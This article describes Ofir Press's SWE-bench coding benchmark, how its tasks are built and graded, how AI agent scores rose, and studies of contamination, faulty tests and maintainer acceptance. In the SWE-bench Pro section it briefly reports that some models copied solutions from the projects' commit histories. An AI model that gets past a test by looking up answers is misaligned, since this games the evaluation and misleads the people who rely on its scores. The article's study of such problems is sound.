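# Ofir Press on the progress of AI coding agents

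## Ofir Press and how SWE-bench scores coding agents

Ofir Press is a machine-learning researcher who builds benchmarks, tests that AI developers use to compare their models. The best known is SWE-bench, which he and six colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published in October 2023. It measures how often a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can fix real bugs in existing software. OpenAI stopped using the test in 2026, but acknowledged in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had become a standard metric in the release of leading models. Scores rose from about 2% of the tasks in 2023 to most of them in 2025, and Press has explained and forecast that rise in public posts and talks.

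Ofir Press worked on the design of language models before he turned to benchmarks. According to an April 2026 copy of his About page, he earned degrees at Tel Aviv University and a PhD at the University of Washington under Noah Smith, and spent six years trying to improve models without making them larger or slower. Weight tying, from a 2017 paper with Lior Wolf, makes a model use the same table of numbers to read words in and to choose the next word. ALiBi, from 2022, encodes word positions in a way that lets a model handle longer texts than those it was trained on. The last paper of his PhD dealt with how models are used rather than how they are built. Its method, self-ask, prompts a model to write and answer smaller questions before the main one, using Google Search if needed. Press regards it as an early precursor of today's web-browsing agents.

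He then joined Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists two others there, Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, as equal first authors, and Press as sixth of seven. Jimenez and Yang also led the work on SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work through a repair in steps. Press is the last author on that project, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher, and he counts both men among his mentees. He was still at Princeton in April 2025, according to his affiliation in *Scaling Data for Software Engineering Agents* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). By May 2026 he had moved to FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, according to *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026).

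### From an old bug to a test

SWE-bench draws on the public records of open-source software projects. Many of these projects keep their code on GitHub, where a user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an *issue*. Somebody writes a change to the code and submits it as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers accept (or "merge") or reject. Careful contributors include tests, which are short programs that run the software and check that it now works as intended. A merged pull request with tests therefore provides a description of the problem, a fix that the maintainers accepted, and an automatic way to tell the broken code from the repaired code.

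Jimenez and Yang tested models by giving them a project as it was just before an issue was fixed and letting them try to fix it. The team collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. They separated the tests in each pull request from the other changes, which served as the reference fix. Then they installed the old version of the project, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the reference fix. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing.

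They also removed candidates that would not install, and those whose tests called a function or class that the fix introduced, since nobody could guess a name that isn't in the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests. Django supplies 850 of the tasks.

For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the complete code from before the fix, but not the tests or the reference fix. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The median reference fix changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

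The agent's answer is a *patch*, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. To grade it, a program restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. Two groups count:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. They check whether the reported problem is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests passed both before and after. They check whether the patch has broken anything that used to work.

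The median task has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second. A task earns credit only if all of them pass, and a test that never runs counts as a failure.

### A matplotlib bug, from report to verdict

The task matplotlib-24362 is a typical small one. Matplotlib's `subplots` function lays out several charts together, and its `sharey` setting determines whether they share a vertical axis. A user reported that `sharey=1` stopped the function with an error. Programmers often write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and the user expected both to work. The error occurred because the code checked whether the value belonged to Python's true-or-false type. The number 1 does not, so it went on to a second check that accepted only words such as "all" and "none".

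Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, this issue and the file that needed changing. Claude 2 widened the condition to also accept any value equal to 1 or 0. The maintainers' fix instead treated anything other than a word as a yes-or-no value and dropped an old warning about whole numbers in that position. The grading program ran one fail-to-pass test, `test_shared`, and 39 pass-to-pass tests, without comparing the two fixes. All 40 tests passed, so the task counted as resolved.

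Claude 2 failed on an issue that looks even simpler. Astropy, a library for astronomers, could not read a data file whose commands were in lower case, because the code searched for capitals. Claude 2 found the search pattern and changed its capitals to lower case, whereas the maintainers made the search ignore case. Claude 2's patch failed the new test and some of the old ones, presumably because files with commands in capitals no longer worked.

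Few of Claude 2's failures under this strict marking were near misses, so more generous marking would have added little to its score. The team sorted 1,078 of the model's patches by outcome, all from a run in which it was given the right files. Of these, 110 resolved their tasks. Another 26 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and 35 passed only some of the new tests. The remaining 907 passed none of the new tests, and 436 of those also broke working code.

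### What a percentage stands for

The main score is the *resolved rate*, the share of tasks on which the patch passes every required test. The best score in the original paper was Claude 2's 1.96%, or 45 of the 2,294 tasks. According to the release history on the SWE-bench website, SWE-agent scored 12.47%, or 286 tasks, in March 2024.

Those figures are for the full set. Running it is slow and expensive, and developers can learn little from scores near zero, so in March 2024 the team released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. Lite favours self-contained bug fixes and is somewhat easier. Claude 2 resolved 3% of it, compared with about 2% of the full set.

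SWE-bench Verified, the version behind most of the scores that companies published later, came out in August 2024 and was meant to remove faulty tasks. Some of the original tasks were close to impossible because the issue was too vague or the tests required details missing from the issue. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of them. From the rest, they kept as many of the longer tasks as they could and drew the others at random, for a total of 500. Each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a score of 80% means 400 solved tasks.

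OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified with the best agent program the company tried, so the change of set alone roughly doubled its score. OpenAI argued that the screening had removed impossible tasks, not merely hard ones. It had some evidence for this, because scores also rose within individual bands of difficulty, which would not happen if Verified simply had more easy tasks. Still, a chart that runs from a full-set score in 2023 to a Verified score in 2025 combines two different scales.

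Verified also consists mostly of small tasks. The developers judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks, and more than an hour for only 45. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the reference fixes for the under-15-minute tasks change five lines on average. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django.

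SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but on its *SWE-bench Verified* page Epoch AI reports results for the 484 it could validate on its own machines. A score of 80% there means about 387 solved tasks.

### The model and the program around it

A SWE-bench score measures a coding agent rather than a model alone. The agent combines a model with a *scaffold*, the program that gives the model tools and passes back their results.

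Claude 2 had almost no scaffold in 2023. A standard search formula ranked the project's files by the words they shared with the issue, and the model read the top few and wrote one patch without running anything. In one common configuration, the search missed every file that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 tasks instead of 45, so even the first score measured the search program as well as the model.

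SWE-agent replaced that single attempt with a loop. The model issues a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. Its tools include a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search command, and an editor that checks code for errors as the model changes it. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% (8 tasks) to 28.3% (85 tasks), depending on the scaffold.

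The gap remained a year later. Brand and Denain measured 33% on Verified for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. They concluded that the scaffold affects the result as much as the model does. That may be too strong as a general rule, since their other examples show gaps of 8 to 10 points. But even gaps of that size are a good reason to distrust small differences between scores from different laboratories.

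Press's group addressed the problem with a separate ranking, Bash Only, for which it runs every model on the 500 Verified tasks with the same deliberately simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python. According to the notes on the SWE-bench ranking, the team makes general fixes to the setup but does not tune it for higher scores. Comparing results within Bash Only therefore comes much closer to comparing the models alone.

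### What the design leaves out

Every SWE-bench task starts with a problem that somebody has already written up and comes from a change that the maintainers chose to merge, so the agent never has to decide what to build. SWE-bench Verified narrows the work further because its reviewers removed vague requests, which Brand and Denain note are a normal part of an engineer's job.

In SWE-bench, the agent also doesn't have to discover that anything is wrong. A newer benchmark, SWE-sweep, supplies the code without a bug report. Researchers from Meta, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere gathered 4,100 past bugs from 100 projects for it. The best model on the first ranking, OpenAI's Astra 6, fixed 9.5% of them, according to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

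SWE-bench also leaves out system design. Its projects are mature, so other people made the large decisions years earlier, and the average reference fix touches fewer than two files. Yang and colleagues, including Press, contrast these localized changes with the decisions involved in starting a program from nothing, such as which language to use, how to divide up the code, and how to represent the data. Their ProgramBench gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, without the source code, and requires it to write a new program that behaves the same way.

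The last omission is code review. Maintainers read a pull request before merging it and can reject code that works. SWE-bench only runs the tests, and Jimenez and colleagues conceded in the original paper that this cannot guarantee reliable code. In one of their examples, SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for the benchmark, wrote a patch for Requests, a library for fetching web pages. The patch passed all 81 tests, so the task counted as resolved. The researchers thought a human reviewer would probably not have welcomed it, because it bypassed the function the project already used for the purpose.

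## How scores rose, and what Press forecast

The best published SWE-bench scores rose from about 2% in October 2023 to nearly 80% in early 2026, though the set of tasks changed during that time. The first big gain, from 2% to 12%, came from a better scaffold, and most of the later gains came from better models.

| Date | Score | Task set | Model and scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.96% | Full set, 2,294 tasks | Claude 2, one attempt after a file search |
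| March 2024 | 12.47% | Full set, 2,294 tasks | GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent |
| December 2024 | 71.7% | Verified, 500 tasks | OpenAI's o3, in the company's own set-up |
| July 2025 | 65% | Verified, 500 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent |
| February 2026 | 76.8% | Verified, 500 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent |
| February 2026 | 79.2% | Verified, 500 tasks | Best listed result with any scaffold |

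OpenAI reported the o3 score itself, as a speaker on the podcast Latent Space pointed out at the end of 2024. The 79.2% comes from Zero Shot Press' *The Benchmark Revolution*, a chapter of an online book. It is the least reliable entry, because the chapter labels all its scores as Verified, starting with 2.7% in January 2024, seven months before Verified existed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.7% on Lite. Comparable figures for late-2026 models do not seem to be public.

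The first and last scores in the table come from different task sets, scaffolds and models, and no fixed factor converts a score on one set into a score on another. At the end of 2024, the agent OpenHands solved 29% of the full set and 53% of Verified, according to the same podcast episode. Cosine's agent Genie solved 30% of the full set, 44% of Verified and 50% of Lite, according to another Latent Space episode. Although the two agents scored almost the same on the full set, OpenHands scored nine points higher on Verified.

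Lite allows a fairer comparison over time because its 300 tasks stayed the same. Claude 2 solved 3% of them with the 2023 method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 48% in SWE-agent, according to *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a paper Press co-wrote on training data. So scores rose about sixteenfold on the same tasks, even without the switch to Verified.

### The step from 2% to 12%

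When SWE-bench came out, people "were afraid to even attempt it", Press said in a late-2024 interview with the video presenter Matthew Berman, according to *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent*, a recap by Berman's outlet, Forward Future. Press's group therefore began to build an agent itself in October 2023. Only two of the group's seven members, Yang and Jimenez, worked on it full time, as Gergely reported in *How do AI software engineering agents work?* (2024). Press thought a score of 6% was an ambitious target and promised the team gelato if they reached it, and they scored 12.47%.

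A better model cannot explain that jump. Given files from a search program and a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the full set, less than Claude 2. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues reported in *SWE-agent* (2024) that the same model solved 12.47% when it used SWE-agent. On Lite, they also tested GPT-4 Turbo working in steps with only an ordinary Linux command line. It solved 8 of the 300 tasks with the single attempt, 33 with the command line and 54 with SWE-agent. A little over half of the gain came from letting the model act, look at the result and act again, and the rest came from tools designed for it. The extra steps made SWE-agent more expensive, at about $1.67 per solved task on Lite, against 13 cents for the single attempt.

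The researchers then changed one tool at a time to see which ones mattered. Without the special editing command, the score on Lite fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. It fell to 12.7% when the model saw whole files instead of 100 lines at a time. With a search command that showed matches one by one, as editors for human programmers do, the score was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no search commands at all. The model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

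Editing gave the team the most trouble. Press told Berman that they struggled for weeks to get the agent to edit files correctly, until Yang suggested adding a *linter*, a program that checks code for errors such as faulty syntax. SWE-agent runs it on each edit, throws out edits that fail, and prompts the model to try again.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition had announced a similar score, 13.86%, for Devin, an agent whose workings it kept private. Press describes SWE-agent on his website as the first open-source agent to pass 10%.

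### Better models on the same scaffold

Researchers later ran newer models in SWE-agent, which gives a rough measure of how much the models improved. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo had solved 18.0% of the tasks, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4o, 23.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of the last gain may have come from the scaffold, since the team released a reworked SWE-agent 1.0 in March 2025. Still, the 25-point gain between the two Claude versions is larger than the gain GPT-4 Turbo got from the original SWE-agent.

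Scores also still depended on the scaffold. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of Verified in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands. Anthropic released two versions of the model under that name in 2024, so part of the gap may come from a difference in model version.

By the middle of 2025, an elaborate scaffold raised scores much less than before. SWE-bench's *Show HN* (2025), a post on the forum Hacker News dated 31 July, describes the team's attempt to write the simplest agent that would still score near the top. The resulting agent, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, without the viewing, searching and editing tools that had been so important in 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65% of Verified, while most of the more elaborate agents solved about 70%, a difference of about 25 of the 500 tasks.

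Three other models, including o3, solved between 50% and 60% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, which is why scores seem to fall between then and July 2025. OpenAI's use of its own set-up probably explains part of the difference, though the o3 it released may also not have been the same as the one it announced.

Scores in mini-SWE-agent continued to rise. The project's documentation lists 74% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026 the team ran a new batch of models, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, as Willison reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). He welcomed the run because the companies had not scored their own models. The gain over July 2025 is about 12 points, or 59 tasks, and little of it can be credited to the scaffold, since mini-SWE-agent has almost none. The gain is still not an exact measure of the models'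 improvement. According to SWE-bench, results from releases 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because they receive the model's commands in different ways.

The top ten models in the February ranking scored within seven points of each other, with Claude Haiku 4.5 tenth at 70.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 beat its successor, Opus 4.6, by six tasks.

The set-up still had some effect on scores. That same month, Epoch AI overhauled its own version of the test, with a new scaffold, new environments for running the code and new limits on how much text a model could read and write. When it re-ran key models, they performed significantly better.

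### Press's explanation: training for many steps

After OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, Press posted a hypothesis that scores were jumping because developers were finally training their models for tasks that take many steps. Earlier models had been trained mainly to write one good answer to one request, but a coding agent has to issue dozens of commands, interpret the output, and recover when something goes wrong.

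The agents of early 2024 failed in ways that fit this account. In their Hacker News post, Press's colleagues recalled that models often reran a failed command unchanged, and treated a command that produced no output as if it had never run. These are mistakes in using a computer, and even a model that is good at Python can make them. Much of the code in early scaffolds worked around them. By 2025, the team wrote, companies had "invested a whole lot of money" in making their models good agents, and the workarounds were no longer needed.

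The shrinking value of scaffolds also supports the hypothesis. SWE-agent's tools let GPT-4 Turbo solve 64% more tasks on Lite than it could with a plain command line. In mid-2025, the fancier agents solved only about 8% more of Verified than mini-SWE-agent did. But a generally more capable model would also need less help, so this evidence fits both explanations.

SWE-smith comes closer to a direct test, although its main purpose was to produce training data cheaply. The researchers chose 128 Python projects, none of them among the 12 in SWE-bench, and added bugs to working code instead of collecting old ones. They had a language model rewrite functions, used a program to delete conditions or swap operators, and undid past improvements. They kept a bug only if it made at least one existing test fail, and a language model then wrote many of the bug reports. This produced about 50,000 tasks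 for $1,360 and some 20 hours of human work.

They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet use SWE-agent to attempt 8,686 of the tasks, and recorded every step. It succeeded in 36% of its attempts. The researchers selected 5,016 complete runs from the successes and used them to train Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Qwen's score on Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%.

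In a smaller trial, the same Qwen model solved 28.2% after training on only 500 successful runs from older teacher models. That is too few examples to teach a model much new programming, so it may well have been learning how to go about a repair: find the file, reproduce the bug, edit the code and run the tests.

Training on finished software fixes without the steps that led to them had worked far less well. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes and used them to train SWE-Llama, which had to write its patch in one go. The larger version, with 13 billion parameters, solved 0.7% of the full set and about 1% of Lite. A Qwen model about half that size solved 11.7% of Lite after training on some 2,000 SWE-smith runs. The comparison is loose because Qwen was a newer model and worked inside an agent.

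Later experiments found the same effect. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that resolved rates rose as the researchers added recorded runs to the training data, and that larger models gained more from them. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), training on tasks drawn from real projects raised an open 30-billion-parameter model from 22.0% to 64.0% on Verified. The researchers also tested older training sets and got slightly worse results from SWE-smith than from SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real issues. They concluded that models learn more from real bugs than from artificial ones. This disagreement is about which tasks to use, and doesn't contradict Press's point about multi-step training.

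These experiments cannot establish why o3 did so well. The SWE-smith model learned by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 58.2% of Verified in the same scaffold, so the method passes on a skill that another model already has, whereas OpenAI had to produce that skill in the first place. o3 was also built to reason at length before answering, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of that from the effect of practice at multi-step work. In a short post, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, gave an insider's view close to Press's. He linked the rise from Devin's 13% to more than 75% with two years of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, but he gave even more credit to better tests.

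Press's hypothesis is therefore a good explanation of why open models improved so quickly, and a plausible one for the leading commercial models.

### Forecasts and hopes

Press made few forecasts that anyone can check. The 6% for SWE-agent was a target, but he considered it ambitious, so it also shows roughly what he expected. The team reached twice that score within about six months.

He also hoped that open models of about 40 billion parameters would reach 40% on SWE-bench Lite and 6% on SciCode, another benchmark he helped to create, which tests programming for scientific research. Open models matter to university groups, which can download and retrain them. The Lite target was still far off at the end of 2024, as SWE-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model from that year solved 15.3% of the tasks.

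In spring 2025, the SWE-smith model solved 92 tasks on Lite, or 30.7%, short of the 120 tasks (40%) needed to fulfill the first half of the hope. Its score of 40.2% was on Verified.

The 30-billion-parameter model of 2026 very probably did reach the hoped-for Lite score. Its 64.0% is also a Verified score, but the SWE-smith paper lists ten combinations of model and scaffold with results on both sets, and their Lite scores were between 68% and 82% of their Verified scores. At those ratios, 64.0% corresponds to between 44% and 53% on Lite. Neither result measures performance on SciCode, so the hope for 6% on that benchmark remains unassessed.

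In his longest-range statement, from the Berman interview, Press speculated that in ten to fifteen years (2034 to 2039, counting from late 2024) "there might not be a need for traditional programmers", with AI doing most of the coding while people write specifications and check the results. Because he said "might", the statement will be hard to prove wrong even then.

Press gave that interview with Jimenez and their colleague Kilian Lieret, so other predictions from it are harder to attribute. Video Highlight's *SWE-Agent Team Interview*, an automatic summary of the video, includes a prediction that AI tools would gradually get better at fixing bugs over the next few years while programmers remained necessary, but it does not identify the speaker.

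SWE-bench's media coverage list, *Press*, includes another interview from the same winter, dated 13 January 2025, in which Jay Alammar talked to the SWE-bench authors at the NeurIPS conference. No transcript seems to be public. Ofir Press does not appear to have published a dated forecast of the 65% that mini-SWE-agent reached in 2025 or of the scores near 80% that followed. He gave his hypothesis about multi-step training after the jump it explains, and did not use it to predict future scores.

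## Whether rising scores show better software engineering

Anyone who reads a rising SWE-bench score as a sign of better software engineering relies on three premises:

1. The models work out the fixes and do not recall them from their training data.
2. The hidden tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones.
3. A patch that passes the tests is one that a project could use.

The premises can fail at different times. Recalled answers and lax tests make a score too high, while overly strict tests make it too low.

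### Solving the tasks or recalling the answers

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is vulnerable to contamination because its tasks come from public code. Newell, who has run versions of the test more than 100 times to evaluate software products, points out that every task predates October 2023. One task was an issue from 2017. The training data of most leading models runs to 2023 or 2024, so it almost certainly includes many of the issues and their fixes.

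That alone doesn't show that a model remembers them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, gives evidence that some models do. The company first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 named the setting in its written reasoning and placed it in roughly the right version of Django.

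OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to get the other models to reproduce them. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail the replies contained, and a second check made sure that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given a fragment of an issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that Django's maintainers had added to a login function. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in Astropy's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changed lines of another Django fix from the task's identifier alone.

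These examples prove that the models had memorised some answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, and a model that recalls a fix when questioned may not use it in an ordinary run. The company gave no figure to support its strong claim that gains on Verified increasingly reflect "how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time".

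*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, a 2025 study, included a comparison group. The researchers showed models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The models were right up to 76% of the time on Verified, but at most 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Part of that gap may come from general familiarity with famous projects, since an experienced Django developer could also guess where a login bug is likely to be. The study also reports that when models had to reproduce the corrected function, their wording matched the real code much more closely on Verified than on similar tests, which is harder to explain by general familiarity.

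In a post of 4 June, Press (2026) defended SWE-bench and ProgramBench against the contamination objection. His first argument was, "Scores are ~0% at first, showing models don't memorize answers."

This argument is strong for the models of 2023. The fixes were already public, yet Claude 2 failed about 95% of the tasks even when the researchers gave it the right files, which should have made any memorised fix easier to reproduce. Claude 2 may have remembered fragments, but not enough to pass many tests.

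A low score in 2023, however, is weak evidence about a model trained in 2025. By then the tasks and their answers had also circulated as a benchmark for two years, which gave developers more chances to collect them by accident. OpenAI's examples all come from models released more than two years after SWE-bench, so Press can be right about the models at launch and OpenAI about the later ones. Press's argument is more up to date for ProgramBench, since every leading model scored 0% when that benchmark came out in 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*. But it will weaken as newer models train on newer data.

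Press's second point was about cheating by post-training, in which a developer trains a model on a benchmark's solutions after its general training. This is deliberate, whereas the problem OpenAI described can happen by accident, when a developer gathers public code in bulk and picks up the same solutions.

The gains by SWE-agent and Qwen 2.5 Coder are better evidence than the launch scores that memorization cannot explain the whole rise. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score more than ninefold without changing the model's training data, and Qwen 2.5 Coder made its large gain after training on repairs to projects outside SWE-bench.

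Contamination is a more serious worry near the top of the scale, where gains are small. OpenAI noted that the best score on Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or by about 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 alone had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. These may not be the same tasks that raised the best score, but recalling solutions from training could plausibly produce a gain of that size.

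### Whether the tests grade fairly

Many of the nearly impossible tasks are hard because of their tests. OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible.

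In 49 of these tasks, a patch could pass the tests only if it matched details of one particular solution. In one, a user of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had asked for its diagrams to take account of type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before the tests run. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove this kind of task when they built SWE-bench, so at least one got past both their filter and the later human review.

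In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the issue had not requested. One issue reported that a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, left out one answer. The pull request that fixed it also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported problem but failed on the other two. In *State of Benchmarks*, Chen describes a more extreme case from xarray, a data library. The issue describes one problem, but the fix deals with five and runs to more than 150 lines. Chen found no successful attempt among more than 100 public submissions.

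The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It picked ones that o3 struggled with, and faulty tasks are bound to be common among those. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in Verified, still more than the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to Chen. The tests for the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently clearly accept at least some fixes, but they could still be too lax, which an audit of failures would not reveal.

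Overly strict tests cannot explain why scores rose, because the tests stayed the same. They lowered every model's score, so models were probably somewhat better at well-posed tasks than their scores suggested. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and anything above that would have to come from recall or lucky guesses. The limit is not quite that firm, since a model can sometimes guess a function's name from a project's naming conventions. Still, the best models were close to it by February 2026, and further gains on Verified had become hard to interpret.

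OpenAI had a competitive interest here. When it gave up on Verified, its GPT-5.2 had scored 80.0%, slightly behind the 80.9% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI published enough detail about its examples for others to check them against the public code.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that also turns past code changes into tasks. OpenAI's models had shown fewer signs of contamination on it, and none could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The company withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher who reviewed the agents' findings counted 200 broken tasks. Human engineers,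 with five assigned to each task, counted 249.

This time OpenAI also looked for weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers named weak tests more often than any other fault. The agents' figure was 4.1%.

The best score on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the best model solved 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests explain at most about 69 of those. In the remaining 36 or so, the model apparently met requirements that the instructions had left out or contradicted.

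Some models may have looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change. Models can do this without remembering the solutions from training, so even a test free of contamination can expose its answers.

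OpenAI traced the faults to the method that Pro shares with SWE-bench. Maintainers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with the contributor, and do not try to define every acceptable solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published a study of whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept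 each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one. METR treated the 68% as a measure of how much such decisions vary and divided the models' acceptance rates by it. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score was 50%.

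Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. With the average gap, a model that passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks would have an adjusted score of 36, which corresponds to maintainers actually accepting only 24 or 25 of its patches.

Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not properly fix the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests missed these faults. The rejections in this second group count against the second premise as well as the third, because they show that some of Verified's tests are too lax.

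METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete 50% of the time, measuring length by the time a human would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most Verified tasks are short, but it considers the large difference between them reliable.

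The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The review conditions were also artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human fixes. The newest model tested dates from autumn 2025, so the share of unacceptable patches may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

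One of METR's checks is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. To test its assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests, METR had them review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failing patch for only one of those tasks. If strict tests often rejected good work, that number should have been higher. The sample was small, though, and not random. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human fixes, so a patch could fail an unfair test and still not meet their high standards.

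The trend in the maintainers' decisions matters more than the gap for judging what rising scores mean. Maintainers accepted more patches from the newer models, which is good evidence that the rise on SWE-bench reflects a real improvement. Acceptance grew 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this difference weak. When it counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

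The maintainers' reasons also show progress that a pass-or-fail score does not measure. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

### Low launch scores and the filtering objection

In his guide *How to Build Good Benchmarks*, Press recommends building benchmarks on which models score very low at launch. Chen quotes his advice to "think of benchmarks that would have systems achieving -200% at launch". Press means questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. Such a test takes longer to reach *saturation*, the point at which leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Chen says Verified reached that point in about 15 months.

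The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that this is the wrong goal because it tempts benchmark developers to lower the launch score artificially. They can run a leading model on their candidate tasks and keep only the ones it fails.

Suppose the model solves 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks. The developers publish the other 300, so the model scores 0%. A second model is equally able, but its mistakes are independent of the first model's, so it solves 70% of the published tasks, or 210 of the 300. The best score rises from 0% to 70% even though models have not improved.

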